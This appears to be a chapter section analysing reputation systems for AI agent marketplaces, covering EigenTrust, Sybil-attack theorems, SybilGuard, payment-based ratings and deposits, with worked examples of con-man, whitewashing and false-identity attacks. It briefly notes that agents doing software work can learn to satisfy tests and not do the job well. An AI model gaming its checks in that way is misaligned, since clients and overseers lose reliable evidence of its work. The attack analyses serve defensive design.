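FIRE gives each buyer its own view of the translator. EigenTrust, which Sep Kamvar, Mario Schlosser and Hector Garcia-Molina published in 2003, calculates one score per agent for the whole network. They designed it to keep fake files out of file-sharing networks, whose members are called peers. EigenTrust is based on the idea that if agent A trusts agent B, A should also give some trust to the agents B trusts.

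For each peer *j*, peer *i* subtracts the number of bad dealings from the number of good ones and replaces any negative result with zero. It then divides each result by the total of all its results, so that its ratings, written *cᵢⱼ*, add up to 1. Without this normalisation, a peer could gain influence by claiming thousands of good dealings with its friends.

The scores then pass through the network in rounds. In each round, every peer's score is divided among the others in proportion to the ratings it gives. A fixed share *a* of the total goes to a few peers that the designers chose in advance, known as pre-trusted peers. If *tᵢ* is the current score of peer *i*, and *qⱼ* is peer *j*'s share among the pre-trusted peers, the new score of peer *j* is:

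(1 − *a*) × (the sum of *cᵢⱼtᵢ* over all peers *i*) + *aqⱼ*

In a network of three peers, A gives B a rating of 0.75 and C a rating of 0.25. B gives A and C 0.5 each, and C gives B a rating of 1. A is the only pre-trusted peer, *a* is 0.2, and A starts with the entire score.

In the first round, A's score of 1 splits into 0.75 for B and 0.25 for C. Multiplying by 0.8 leaves 0.60 and 0.20, and the remaining 0.20 goes back to A. In the second round, A receives half of B's 0.60, which is 0.30. B receives 0.15 from A and 0.20 from C, and C receives 0.05 from A and 0.30 from B. Multiplying each total by 0.8 and adding the fixed 0.20 to A's gives scores of 0.44 for A, 0.28 for B and 0.28 for C.

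| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| After round 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| After round 2 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Final scores | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Final scores if C is the pre-trusted peer | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.40 |

With repeated rounds, the scores settle at the same values whatever the starting scores, but those values depend on who is pre-trusted. In the table's last row, C scores more than twice as much as A, although every rating is the same as before. Before, C scored less than A. Whoever chooses the pre-trusted peers therefore has part of the power of a central authority, even if the peers share the calculation among themselves.

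The pull towards pre-trusted peers stops a group from keeping its score just by rating its own members well. Suppose D and E rate only each other, and nobody else rates them. If *a* is zero, they keep whatever score they started with, but if *a* is 0.2, they lose a fifth of their remaining score each round, so it shrinks towards zero. The protection weakens as soon as an honest peer rates D well, because some of that peer's score then flows to D and circulates between D and E. Whether any formula of this kind can withstand unlimited false identities is a separate mathematical question.

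A buyer could avoid the common centre by treating its own contacts as the pre-trusted peers. Different buyers would then get different scores, and a buyer without contacts would have no pre-trusted peers to start from.

EigenTrust scores also give a buyer less information than the beta estimate does. Because they are shares of a fixed total, they rank the translators but don't show whether the best is 60% or 99% reliable, so the buyer can't compare them with its 97% threshold. EigenTrust sets negative results to zero, which means a peer rates another that has cheated it ten times the same as one it has never met.

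### How agents with real identities can still cheat

All these methods can fail even when every agent has one lasting identity. An agent can build a good record with small jobs and then use it for one large fraud. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for US$135,805. Two of them had good ratings, earned partly through honest sales and partly by praising each other. The buyer became suspicious just before the purchase, and the sale fell through.

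A translator that has done forty small jobs well has a beta estimate of 41/42, or 0.976, which is enough to win the supply contract. If it then sabotages the contract, its estimate falls only to 41/43, or 0.95. Jøsang and Ismail allow larger transactions to count for more. If every 100 euros at stake counts as one job, a 10,000-euro loss counts as a hundred failures and lowers the estimate to 0.29. Later clients would see this lower estimate, but the furniture maker would still have seen 0.976 when it awarded the contract. It would have been safer counting only earlier jobs with similar sums at stake, though there may be none.

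An agent can also cheat repeatedly and keep its reputation. Salehi-Abari and White used *DART*, a simulation framework from 2010, to test published trust models against agents designed to exploit them. DART assumes that identities are fixed and verified, so the attacks don't rely on false names. In one experiment, a "con-man" agent repeatedly cooperated for a while and then cheated once, while its partner used one of the published models to decide how far to trust it.

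One of the models, Regret, uses a recency-weighted average of past ratings. Over 400 interactions, trust in the con-man, on a scale from −1 to 1, settled between 0.66 and 0.95, depending on the version of its strategy. FIRE reacted more strongly to each betrayal because it gives more weight to recent ratings, but the con-man could exploit it too. Salehi-Abari and White also report a mathematical analysis in which the attack worked on Regret, FIRE and probabilistic trust models whatever their settings.

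A translator that cheats once in forty jobs is, on average, about 97.5% reliable. But it is a mistake to assume that its failures occur at random, because the translator can choose to cheat on the most valuable job.

Salehi-Abari and White propose a remedy called AER, in which trust recovers more slowly after any betrayal and falls further with each new one. In their simulations, the con-man ended with low trust under every version of its strategy. AER probably also penalizes honest agents that make occasional mistakes, because an error every twenty jobs looks the same to a client as a fraud every twenty jobs.

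Some agents deal honestly with others but lie as witnesses. In another DART experiment, 75% of 200 agents used a trust model and the rest were malicious. The agents using the model gradually dropped their connections to the malicious ones, until the two groups were separate. Salehi-Abari and White then replaced a fifth of the malicious agents with "enticers", which dealt honestly with everyone but recommended their malicious partners. With enticers present, the groups did not separate, and the agents using the model had to break off many more bad connections. They believed the enticers' recommendations because the enticers had always treated them well.

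The trusting agents did considerably better when they kept a separate score for each neighbour's testimony. This supports Klos and La Poutré's distinction and is evidence against any formula that, like EigenTrust's, uses one score to judge both an agent's behaviour and its testimony.

A translator might also serve some clients well and cheat others. Suppose it does good work for 95 large companies and cheats five small ones. The estimate from all 100 reports is 96/102, or 0.94, but the estimate from the five small clients alone is 1/7, or 0.14. The furniture maker's agent could use only reports from firms of similar size, but it would first have to suspect that size matters, and would then have only five reports to go on. Its own experience would reveal the problem only after the translator had cheated the furniture maker too.

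Honest clients may be afraid to complain. Huynh and colleagues point out that an agent that gives a signed reference reveals its opinion to the agent it is rating. That agent may retaliate against a bad rating, or treat the client better next time to get a good one. Jøsang and Ismail also note that negative feedback is hard to obtain. Suppose 30 of a translator's 100 jobs were bad, and half of the clients who got bad work didn't report it. The estimate would then be 71/87, or 0.82, even though every report was true.

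One proposed solution is to pay agents for their reports. In a scheme that Radu Jurca and Boi Faltings published in 2003, broker agents buy reports and sell the combined results, and the payments are designed so that agents who misreport gradually lose money. Huynh and colleagues note that the scheme handles only yes-or-no reports. Salehi-Abari and White add that it fails when most agents lie or when liars coordinate.

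Careful agents don't necessarily drive cheats out of a market. Salehi-Abari and White ran simulations in which 34% of the agents were malicious. As "naive" agents, which cooperated with everyone, gradually replaced careful ones, the careful agents' payoffs did not change but the malicious agents' payoffs rose. Once 44% of the agents were naive, malicious agents had higher payoffs than careful ones.

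### Newcomers

A translator with no record has a beta estimate of 1/2, which is high enough to get the brochure but not the contract. A translator whose estimate had fallen to 0.3 would gain by whitewashing, or taking a new identity, because it would start again at 1/2.

SPORAS removes this incentive by giving newcomers the lowest possible score, so no existing member can score below a newcomer. Huynh and colleagues observe that this also penalises honest newcomers and may discourage them from joining. FIRE produces no trust value for a provider with no history. Huynh and colleagues suggest that such a provider could join a recognised quality scheme, much as a garage becomes an authorised dealer, but the buyer must still decide which issuers to accept.

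Some buyer has to risk being the first to hire each new translator. In the FIRE simulation, consumers sometimes chose an unknown provider to learn about it, and did so less often as they gained experience. A consumer that chose badly received the poor service itself, while its rating helped later consumers. An agent that considers only its own principal's interests would therefore prefer to let others try new providers first.

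### Why language-model agents are harder to rate

The formulas treat past jobs as repeated draws from the same source. This assumes that an agent behaves fairly consistently, that its jobs are comparable, and that clients can tell good results from bad. All three assumptions are harder to justify for agents that run on language models.

FIRE's simulations suggest how much users could lose when an owner replaces the model behind an established name. When each provider had a 2% chance per round of switching to a different type, such as from good to bad, FIRE users' average fell from about 6 points to about 4. SPORAS users did no better than those choosing at random. Giving recent ratings more weight helps only after someone has been harmed by the change. If the owner announced the change, the buyer would do better to discard the old ratings immediately.

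A language-model agent may also accept almost any task. Older simulations, such as FIRE's, usually assumed one type of service, so a rating always referred to the same kind of work. But a translation agent might also write advertising copy, check contracts and repair software, and good ratings for forty brochures are weak evidence of how well it understands Japanese contract law.

Outcomes can also be hard to grade. Suppose 30 of a translator's 100 contracts contain serious errors, but its clients can't read Japanese and notice only ten. Their records show 90 good jobs, so the beta estimate is 0.89 instead of about 0.70. TRAVOS would not correct this, because it checks witnesses against the buyer's own observations, and the buyer can't read Japanese either. If many clients check their translations with the same language model, they may all miss the same errors, in which case their forty reports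 provide little more evidence than one.

*AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, May 2026) proposes a design for markets in which agents do software work. It identifies three difficulties: agents can learn to satisfy the test instead of doing the job well, skill at one task doesn't reliably carry over to another, and checks range from a quick automated scan to an expert's review. Under the design, each completed task produces a record of the agent, the task, the result, and the method and strength of the check. The record can also include later disputes or penalties.

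An agent then has a separate "reputation card" for each kind of work. Software called a policy engine uses the relevant card to rank candidates, decide what data an agent may see, set the size of its deposit and require stricter checks where the evidence is weak. The detailed records stay in ordinary storage, while a blockchain holds their cryptographic fingerprints, so no operator can delete a bad result unnoticed.

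The paper illustrates this with an audit of a program that controls $10 million. One candidate has completed 500 debugging tasks, checked by automated tests, with a 92% success rate, and ten security audits, checked only by automated scanners. Its rival has completed 50 debugging tasks with an 88% success rate and 30 expert-reviewed security audits with an 85% success rate. If the buyer pooled all the debugging work and the rival's audits, the beta estimate would be about 0.92 for the first candidate and 0.86 for the rival. The policy engine ignores the debugging and ranks the rival higher because its audits have passed much stronger checks.

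That example is invented, and Chishti and colleagues have not reported a working system or an experiment, so they have not shown that the cards predict future performance better than a single score, or that the design works when agents and reviewers collude. They suggest assigning reviewers at random and having others repeat the check in important cases. It is also unclear how to calculate the scores. The design gives stronger checks more weight, but it only ranks them, with expert review above automated tests and tests above code analysis. To combine the results, someone has to decide how many passed tests are worth one expert's approval.

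Separate cards also leave less evidence on each one. By the beta estimate, a translator would need 33 flawless legal contracts, all checked by someone who reads both languages, before it could win the furniture maker's contract on its legal card alone. Chishti and colleagues suggest that newcomers could begin with larger deposits, low-risk tasks or demonstrations, and leave finding the right balance to future experiments.

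## Can a reputation system withstand unlimited false identities?

A translation agent has forty good reviews, each signed with a different key, but the furniture maker's agent has almost no way to tell how many separate parties hold those keys. John Douceur's 2002 paper *The Sybil Attack* showed that without a central authority to certify identities, one party can always pose as several, except under conditions that Douceur considers unrealistic for any large network.

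His model favours the defenders by assuming that every message reaches everyone within a fixed time and that the cryptography works. The agents have no other channel, because a direct physical connection would already be a form of centrally supplied identification. In this setting, the only direct way to show that two identities belong to different parties is to set them a task that one party could not do alone.

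The task could be a computing puzzle. The buyer's agent sends each identity a different random number and gives it a minute to find a text that, hashed together with that number, produces a result ending in a long run of zeros. With a good hash function, the only method is trial and error, and every extra binary zero doubles the work. Checking an answer takes one calculation. If forty identities solve their puzzles in the same minute, somebody has done forty computers' worth of work. The agent could also make each identity store a large file of random data, or reply within a very short time.

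Such tests measure resources, which parties have in very different amounts. Douceur proves that an attacker with *ρ* times the resources of the weakest honest member can present at least *ρ* identities. If the test must be easy enough for a phone to pass, a rented server with a thousand times the phone's power can pass as a thousand agents. If the buyer's agent tests identities one after another rather than all at once, a single computer can solve each puzzle in turn and present an unlimited number of false identities.

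Sharing the work of testing creates further weaknesses. Suppose agents accept any identity that five accepted identities vouch for. An attacker that gets five identities through the tests can then use them to vouch for any number of others. If honest agents test at different times, even an attacker with one weak computer can gain many identities by presenting a different one to each group of five honest agents. With 10,000 honest agents, it can gain 2,000 identities this way.

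To close all these gaps, every party would need nearly the same resources, all agents would have to test all identities at the same moment, and the number of vouchers required would have to exceed the number of attackers in the whole system. Anyone who can rent a data centre by the hour breaks the first condition. Douceur also warns that some systems that seem to have no authority rely on one without anyone noticing. For example, a network that allows one identity per internet address depends on the organisations that hand out addresses.

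His result is about telling parties apart, so it leaves open whether a reputation system could admit any number of false identities without giving them any influence.

### Copying the whole network

In *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, Cheng and Friedman (2005) treat a reputation system as a function that scores each agent in a graph. The agents are the nodes, and their ratings of each other are the links. The function is symmetric if an agent's score depends only on its position in the graph, so that renaming the agents changes nothing. Counting good reviews is symmetric, and so is any formula that applies the same rule to everybody. Cheng and Friedman proved that no symmetric function is Sybil-proof (immune to false identities), except trivial ones such as giving every agent the same score.

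Suppose that in a network of 100 agents, an honest translator, Tejo, scores higher than a dishonest one, Mondego. Mondego creates 100 false identities, one for each agent in the network, and has them rate each other exactly as the originals did. The enlarged graph now has two identical halves. A symmetric function must score both halves the same way, so the copy of Tejo gets the same score as Tejo. Mondego now owns an identity that ranks level with Tejo, and it can repeat the process until it has 99 such copies. A buyer that picks at random among the 100 top-scoring translators will then get one of Mondego's 99 times in 100.

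The argument works for any formula, so weighting the reviews more cleverly cannot help. Signatures don't help either, because each false identity signs its own ratings. The theorem is about a fixed graph, so it doesn't cover a rule that favours older identities, but Mondego could get around such a rule by creating its copies early and waiting.

### Scores from one buyer's viewpoint

The furniture maker's agent knows which node is its own, information that the copied graph cannot supply. Mondego can copy that node too, but the agent will still start from the original and follow the ratings outwards. A score calculated this way isn't symmetric, and two buyers may score the same translator differently. Cheng and Friedman describe a family of such scores, based on paths and flows through the graph, and give conditions under which they are Sybil-proof. EigenTrust's pre-trusted peers also break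 the symmetry, but that alone does not make a score Sybil-proof.

Maximum flow is the best-known member of the family. Each link has a capacity, such as the amount of good work one agent has received from another. A candidate's score is the largest total that can flow from the buyer's agent to the candidate without exceeding the capacity of any link. Suppose the buyer's agent trusts agent A up to 10 and agent B up to 6. A trusts Tejo up to 5 and B trusts Tejo up to 4, so Tejo scores 9. Only A trusts Mondego, up to 2, so Mondego scores 2.

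If Mondego creates a thousand Sybils and gives them links of a million each, every route to them still passes through the link from A, which has a capacity of 2. By the max-flow min-cut theorem, the largest possible flow equals the smallest total link capacity that must be removed to cut the candidate off from the buyer. Removing A's link cuts off Mondego and all its Sybils, so none of them can score above 2.

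Maximum flow protects the value of a score, in that an attacker cannot raise its own score by adding identities. Rank is harder to protect because an attacker can also move up by lowering the scores of others. Suppose the buyer's agent trusts Mondego up to 5, and Mondego trusts Tejo up to 5. Tejo also gets 3 through A, so Tejo scores 8 and Mondego 5. If Mondego withdraws its praise, Tejo drops to 3 and Mondego ranks higher. Even if praise must stay on record, Mondego can move it to a Sybil that nobody has rated. No flow from the buyer reaches that Sybil, so its praise adds nothing to Tejo's score. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) describes maximum flow as protecting both value and rank, but this example shows that it does not protect rank.

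A reputation system can withstand unlimited false identities if it scores each candidate by its single best path. A path is only as strong as its weakest link, so any path through Mondego is worth at most Mondego's own score. An agent that scores higher than Mondego must get its score from a path that avoids Mondego, and Mondego cannot weaken that path. But this method ignores most of the evidence, because forty independent clients who all praise Tejo count for no more than the best-connected one.

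### When every false identity can collect

Under maximum flow, each of Mondego's thousand Sybils can have a score of 2. Their combined score may not matter to a buyer that wants one translation. But in some networks, agents work for one another without payment, as file-sharing programs do, and a good record entitles an agent to service. The combined score matters there because each Sybil can claim service separately.

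Stannat and colleagues judge an attack in such a network by its return, which is the work that all the attacker's identities receive divided by the work the attacker has done for honest agents. They call an attack strongly beneficial if the attacker receives work without doing any, or if the return grows without limit as the attacker adds identities. In 2011, Sven Seuken and David Parkes published a proof that a wide class of scores allows such attacks. Stannat and colleagues found that the proof counted the attacker's work as zero, although the attacker had first done some honest work to get into the network. Seuken and Parkes agreed with the correction.

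The repaired theorem covers scores that ignore agents without links, depend on an agent's position and not its name, and reward a newcomer for working for someone the scoring agent already has a path to. It also requires that one newcomer's score not fall when another newcomer does the same. Suppose Mondego translates one page for an honest agent and then creates a thousand Sybils. Each Sybil claims to have translated a page for Mondego, and Mondego confirms it. All the Sybils get the same positive score. If that score is enough for each Sybil to earn one page of work, Mondego receives a thousand pages for the one it translated. A second theorem gives a similar result for Sybils in a chain, where each claims to have worked for the one before.

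Stannat and colleagues also prove that a score can resist these attacks if it meets five conditions. The most important one for Mondego's attack limits the combined score of all identities attached to the same agent to what the first would have had alone, so a thousand Sybils behind one agent can score no more in total than a single Sybil. The other conditions keep the total score finite along a chain of Sybils, limit what extra paths can add, cap trust at the weakest step on a path, and give no score to an agent that the scoring agent cannot reach by a path of recorded work.

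This protection also disadvantages honest agents. If an agency vouches for ten good newcomers, they have to share one newcomer's score. The guarantee is also loose, since it excludes only returns that grow without limit. An attacker could always get back a hundred times what it puts in without violating it. The theorem also limits only scores, while agents care about the work they receive. In personalised PageRank, which scores agents using random walks from one agent, the scores never total more than 1, yet Stannat and colleagues cite a proof that attackers can still extract unlimited work from it. Their own result limits work only under the further assumption that limited scores mean limited work.

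### SybilGuard and the scarcity of friends

*SybilGuard* (Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2006) limits how many Sybils an honest member accepts. It uses a graph of friendships between people who trust each other not to launch a Sybil attack. It assumes that links between honest members and Sybils, known as attack edges, are few, because an attacker can create identities far more easily than it can make friends. Each pair of friends shares a secret key, which they can exchange by telephone. An honest member treats everything that arrives under an attacker's key as coming from that attacker, however many identities the attacker has.

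A member (the verifier) decides whether to accept a stranger by comparing their random routes. Each member has a fixed random table that pairs every link a route can arrive on with a link it leaves on. A route starts at a member and follows these tables for a fixed number of steps, *w*. The stranger must register its public key with every member along its route. The verifier accepts the stranger if their routes meet and the member at the meeting point confirms the registration. In the full version, each member runs one route along each of its links, and at least half of the verifier's routes must pass this test.

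Honest routes tend to meet for the same reason that two people in a small crowd often share a birthday. For a network of a million members, Yu and colleagues use routes of about 2,000 steps. Two random sets of 2,000 members out of a million share four members on average, and the chance that they share none is about 2%.

A Sybil's route can reach the verifier's only by crossing an attack edge. Because the tables are fixed, all routes that cross the same edge in the same direction merge and stay merged, so they reach the verifier's route at the same point and by the same link. The register there has one place for each distance from 1 to *w*, so each attack edge lets in at most *w* Sybils, however many the attacker creates. Ten attack edges would let in up to 20,000 Sybils.

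The 20,000 Sybils are about 2% of everyone accepted, so a member chosen at random is very likely to be honest. This suits the jobs Yu and colleagues had in mind, such as storing copies of a file with random members. It suits reputation less well, because few random members will ever have hired Mondego. If the furniture maker's agent instead asks for volunteers who have, all 20,000 Sybils can claim to be past clients, far outnumbering the handful of real ones.

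The bet can fail, first, if attack edges become common. Yu and colleagues prove that an average honest member's route has at most a *gw*/*n* chance of straying into Sybil territory, where *g* is the number of attack edges, *w* the number of steps in the route, and *n* the number of honest members. With a million honest members and 2,000 steps, ten attack edges give a chance of at most 2%. With 500 attack edges the limit is 100%, which guarantees nothing, although Yu and colleagues found the actual risk to be much lower. An attacker can also gain attack edges by taking over the computers of members who already have friends.

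Agents could easily reach such numbers if a link meant less than friendship. If a network linked any two agents that had done business, Mondego could get its 500 attack edges by doing 500 small jobs honestly. The links would therefore have to come from principals who know each other, but a Portuguese furniture maker may have no chain of friends that leads to a Japanese translator.

The honest part of the graph must also be well connected, so that a route soon reaches any part of it. Later measurements suggest that many real social networks are less well connected than this. A group of honest members with only one link to the rest of the graph looks like a cluster of Sybils behind one attack edge, so SybilGuard will tend to reject it. Prost (2026), in *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*, adds that Schoenebeck and colleagues defeated defences of this type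 by attacking at the edge of the network, where honest members have few links too.

### Payments as evidence

Paying a stranger costs money, while claiming a friendship on a network can be free. In *Anduin*, Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) use this difference to rate services that agents pay for through the x402 protocol. They did the work at Circle, which issues USDC, the dollar-linked digital currency used for most of these payments. Circle would benefit if agents came to treat such payments as a sign of trustworthiness.

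Ramji and colleagues' data on x402 cover 16 blockchains over 157 days, from 23 March to 26 August 2026. During this period, 162,882 buyers made 66.1 million payments to 50,390 providers, totaling $6.1 million. The median payment was one cent. They call x402 the largest marketplace for agents and put the next largest payment system's total at about $270,000. The data omit some payments for which both the seller and the submitting service were unknown.

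The simplest way to rate a provider from such records is to count its customers. Mondego can defeat this by paying itself from many addresses, which costs only the transaction fees. A better method counts how many of the buyer's co-users have paid the provider. Co-users are other buyers that have paid a provider the buyer already uses. Online shops recommend products in a similar way. If the furniture maker's agent pays for a legal dictionary, and many other users of that dictionary have paid Tejo, Tejo rises on the furniture maker's list. But Mondego's Sybils can each pay the dictionary a fraction of a cent and become co-users too.

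Anduin takes payment amounts into account. It follows routes from the buyer to a provider the buyer already pays, then to a co-user of that provider, and then to the candidate. Each of the three payments on a route limits how much the route can carry. Ramji and colleagues propose three ratings and compare them on a small graph. In that graph, the buyer has paid the dictionary $4, one co-user has paid $8 to the dictionary and $8 to the candidate, and a second co-user has paid $1 to each.

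| Rating | How it treats the buyer's $4 | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum flow | All co-users share it | The co-users could carry 9, but only 4 is available | 4 |
| Summation | Each co-user can use it in full | 4 for the first co-user plus 1 for the second | 5 |
| Amplified | Multiplied by the number of co-users that have paid both the dictionary and the candidate, then shared | The co-users could carry 9, but only 4 × 2 = 8 is available | 8 |

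Maximum flow often produces ties because every popular candidate reaches the limit set by the buyer's own spending. The other two ratings relax that limit so that agreement among co-users can affect the score.

Ramji and colleagues prove that under all three, a forged rating cannot exceed what the attacker has paid to honest providers, however many Sybils it has. Every route to Mondego runs from a provider the buyer uses to one of Mondego's Sybils. The payments from the Sybils to those providers therefore form a cut, like A's link in the earlier example. If they add up to $10, Mondego's rating cannot exceed 10. Payments that Mondego makes to itself further along the route do not raise that limit. Under maximum flow, a candidate also cannot score more than the buyer has spent in total with the providers it knows.

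### What first place costs

To see whether the ratings are also useful, Ramji and colleagues calculated them from the 90 days up to 21 June and checked which new provider each buyer paid next. Only 3,656 of the 136,646 buyers paid anyone in the following 30 days, and 813 of those first chose an established provider they had not used before. For each of these 813, the test was to use the ratings to pick that provider from a list that averaged about 381.

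Ramji and colleagues then added a dishonest provider to the records and let it create any number of Sybils. They calculated the least it would have to spend to reach a given place on all 813 lists. The costs below include an average fee of 1.7 cents per payment.

| Rating | Buyers whose next provider it ranked first | Cost of first place with all 813 | Cost of a top-ten place with all 813 |
|---|---|---|---|
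| Number of customers | 3.7% | $217,539 | $848 |
| Co-users' spending on the candidate | 12.1% | $0.02 | $0.02 |
| Number of co-users | 23.2% | $358 | $100 |
| Maximum flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $1,701 |
| Summation | 20.0% | $4,330 | $961 |
| Amplified | 22.8% | $8,259 | $1,145 |

The amplified rating predicts purchases about as well as counting co-users does, but an attacker must spend 23 times as much to take first place. It puts the right provider first for 22.8% of buyers, far more than the roughly one in 400 expected from random choice. However, predicting what agents buy is weak evidence of whether they were satisfied, because a client that pays Mondego for a useless translation leaves the same record as a happy one. Repeat purchases would be better evidence, but 51.1% of buyer-provider pairs had only one payment between them. Counting the number of different days on which a buyer paid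 raised the amplified rating's result to 25.5%. Ramji and colleagues left this version out of the main cost comparison because attacking it requires waiting as well as money, and they could not express the waiting time in dollars.

The $8,259 amounts to 20% of what the 813 buyers had spent in the 90 days, or about $10 per buyer. But the buyers who spent the most, and were therefore most worth attacking, had the least protection relative to their spending. An attacker needed $5,490 to capture the 79 largest buyers, who accounted for 91% of the spending, and another $2,769 to capture the other 734, who had spent $3,765 between them. The largest buyer had spent $12,612, and first place on its list cost $291, or 2.3% of that sum. If Mondego could divert a tenth of that buyer's business over the next 90 days, it would recover the $291 four times over. With a count of co-users instead, first place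 would have cost only $1.86.

The attack could cost even less than these figures, which count all money paid to honest providers as lost. Mondego would recover part of that cost if it needed a legal dictionary for its own work or could resell what its Sybils buy.

A larger gap is that the proof assumes no honest customer has ever paid the attacker. Ramji and colleagues reason that any such payment would reflect genuine service. But a provider can serve some customers honestly and cheat others, and then the guarantee on the amplified rating no longer holds. Suppose the candidate in the small graph is Mondego and the only co-user is the first one, an honest client that has paid $8 each to the dictionary and Mondego. The amplified rating is 4, because the buyer's $4 sets the limit. Mondego now creates one Sybil, which pays a cent each to the dictionary and Mondego. Two co-users have now paid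 both, so the buyer's $4 counts as $8, and the honest client's $8 counts in full. The rating doubles to 8, and this costs Mondego a cent and two fees.

The same trick adds at most a cent under summation and nothing under maximum flow. The test could not reveal this difference because the simulated attacker was always a newcomer without real customers. Of the three ratings, the amplified one may be the most expensive for a newcomer to forge but the cheapest for an established provider, so summation looks like the safer choice, although it is slightly less accurate.

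The proof also assumes that the attacker owns none of the providers the buyer already pays. If Mondego sells the furniture maker's agent a cheap, useful service, its Sybils can pay that service instead of the dictionary, and Mondego gets the money back. Under summation, each Sybil can then contribute as much as the furniture maker has paid for that service, while Mondego pays only the fees. Maximum flow still limits the Sybils' total contribution to that amount.

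The ratings also don't account for the size of the next job. If a buyer has spent $50 on one-cent services, first place on its list may cost about $10, yet its agent might use that list to award a contract on which the buyer could lose 10,000 euros. Bazaar, an earlier system for online markets that Ansley Post and colleagues published in 2011, also used maximum flow, but it treated a deal as risky if the price was greater than the flow between buyer and seller. That rule would at least compare the evidence with the price, though a bad translation can do damage far greater than its price.

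An agent that has never paid anyone gets no ratings from Anduin, because it has no known providers from which a route could start. New providers also have no rating until a co-user tries them. Ramji and colleagues suggest that new buyers start from a manually checked list of approved providers. On its first day, the furniture maker's agent would therefore again depend on whoever keeps that list.

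## Can deposits, proofs or entry costs replace a track record?

If clients treat every new name with suspicion, agents no longer benefit from whitewashing (swapping a name with a bad record for a new one), but honest newcomers suffer too. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) calculated how large the burden on newcomers has to be to deter whitewashing.

In their model, members of a market pair up at random each round. If both deal honestly, each gains 1 point. If only one cheats, the cheater gains 2 and the other loses 1. If both cheat, neither gains anything. Everyone can see the full history of every name. After each round, a fixed share of members leaves for good and newcomers replace them.

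If nobody can change names, a simple rule keeps members honest. Each member cheats anyone who broke the rule in the last round and deals honestly with everyone else. The rule fails when members can freely change names, because a cheat can return as a newcomer and get honest treatment at once. Members could instead agree that everyone will stop cooperating as soon as anyone cheats. Newcomers would then get fair treatment, but one malicious member or one honest mistake would end cooperation for everyone.

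Friedman and Resnick's solution is a convention they call "paying your dues". Established members deal honestly with each other but sometimes cheat newcomers, who have to accept it. Suppose a tenth of the members leave after each round. A member that cheats gains 1 extra point and has a 90% chance of staying for the next round, under a new name. In that round it has a 90% chance of meeting an established member, and it loses 2 points if that member cheats it. It also gives up a 10% chance of meeting a newcomer it could have cheated for 1 extra point. If established members cheat newcomers with probability *q*, a member that changes its name loses an average of 0.9 × (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1) × *q*, or 1.71*q* points. Cheating therefore brings no net gain when *q* is at least 1/1.71, or about 58%.

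The dues reduce the average payoff from 1 point per round to about 0.95. If a fifth of the members left after each round, the average would fall to about 0.89, so the dues lower payoffs more in markets where agents come and go quickly. Friedman and Resnick prove that no stable pattern of behaviour does much better in a large market where members sometimes make mistakes.

Newcomers' dues can take milder forms than being cheated. New sellers on eBay had to accept lower prices, and in online playing-card trades, the person without a reputation had to send a card first. A new translation agent might deliver before its client pays. Starting newcomers on small jobs also discourages name changes, but Friedman and Resnick find it less efficient. Low prices benefit established members, whereas nobody gains the business a newcomer loses by being confined to small jobs.

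An entry fee would make newcomers' dues explicit, and those who paid could get full trust from the start. But members differ in wealth. Suppose a poor member values one unit of money at 1 point and a rich member values it at 0.01. If a tenth of the members leave each round, the fee has to be about 111 units to stop the rich member from cheating and paying again. That fee is worth about 111 points to a poor newcomer, who can expect only about 10 points from its whole time in the market and so would stay out. A fee high enough to deter a well-funded fraudster could likewise exclude most hobbyists' agents.

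### How large does a deposit have to be?

An agent gets its deposit, or stake, back unless someone proves that it cheated. Let *g* be the agent's gain from cheating on a job, *D* its deposit, and *d* the chance that someone detects and proves the cheating. Cheating then brings in *g* − *dD* on average, so it doesn't pay if *dD* is at least *g*. Suppose a translator could sell a client's price list for $50, and the client would detect and prove this one time in four. The deposit has to be at least $50 / 0.25, or $200.

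If the judge wrongly convicts honest agents with probability *f*, an honest agent loses *fD* of its deposit on average, and the condition becomes (*d* − *f*)*D* ≥ *g*. With the same $50 gain and one-in-four detection, even a moderately unreliable judge makes deposits expensive.

| Chance of convicting an honest agent | Smallest deposit that deters cheating | Honest agent's average loss per job |
|---|---|---|
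| 0% | $200 | $0 |
| 1% | $208 | $2 |
| 10% | $333 | $33 |
| 20% | $1,000 | $200 |
| 25% | No deposit is enough | – |

Honest translators would have to add these losses to their prices. In the last row, the judge convicts honest and dishonest agents equally often, so both lose equally from a larger deposit.

The deposit also has to cover every job in progress. A translator that puts up $200 once and accepts a hundred jobs could gain $5,000 by cheating on all of them. The deposit also has to stay locked until clients would normally discover problems. A mistranslated delivery clause might cause no trouble for a year, and a translator that could withdraw its money after a week would be gone by then. A long lock is hard on newcomers with little money, much as an entry fee is.

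*AgentCity* (2026), a design for an economy of agents, requires a deposit from each agent when it registers and another for each task. The registration deposit makes each Sybil cost money. An agent that fails to submit proof of its work in time loses 50 units by default.

### Who decides that an agent has cheated?

Friedman and Resnick see one advantage of entry fees over deposits in that nobody has to decide who broke the rules. In *AgentCity*, forfeited deposits go to a treasury that the system's adjudication branch controls. This could give the branch an interest in finding agents guilty.

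*The Agent Economy* (2026) argues that a smart contract can judge whether an agent has done its work. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that can hold money and pay it out when fixed conditions are met. The paper describes it as agreement, escrow and court in one, which it considers necessary because nobody can sue an agent. In its example, an agent submits a cryptographic proof that it has finished a computation, and the contract checks the proof and pays. A contract could also check that a translation arrived on time, but not that it is accurate.

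*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) proposes a design for insuring agents' clients that limits what the judge has to decide. When a client files a claim, the provider has three days to submit a signed record of the job. Software called a verifier compares the record with cryptographic fingerprints stored earlier, which would reveal any changes, and then applies a test from a fixed catalogue. If the provider sends nothing, or the fingerprints don't match, the client wins. A provider therefore can't avoid a claim by staying silent, but an honest provider that is offline for three days also loses. The catalogue must also contain a suitable test, and it is hard to write one for whether a translation is accurate.

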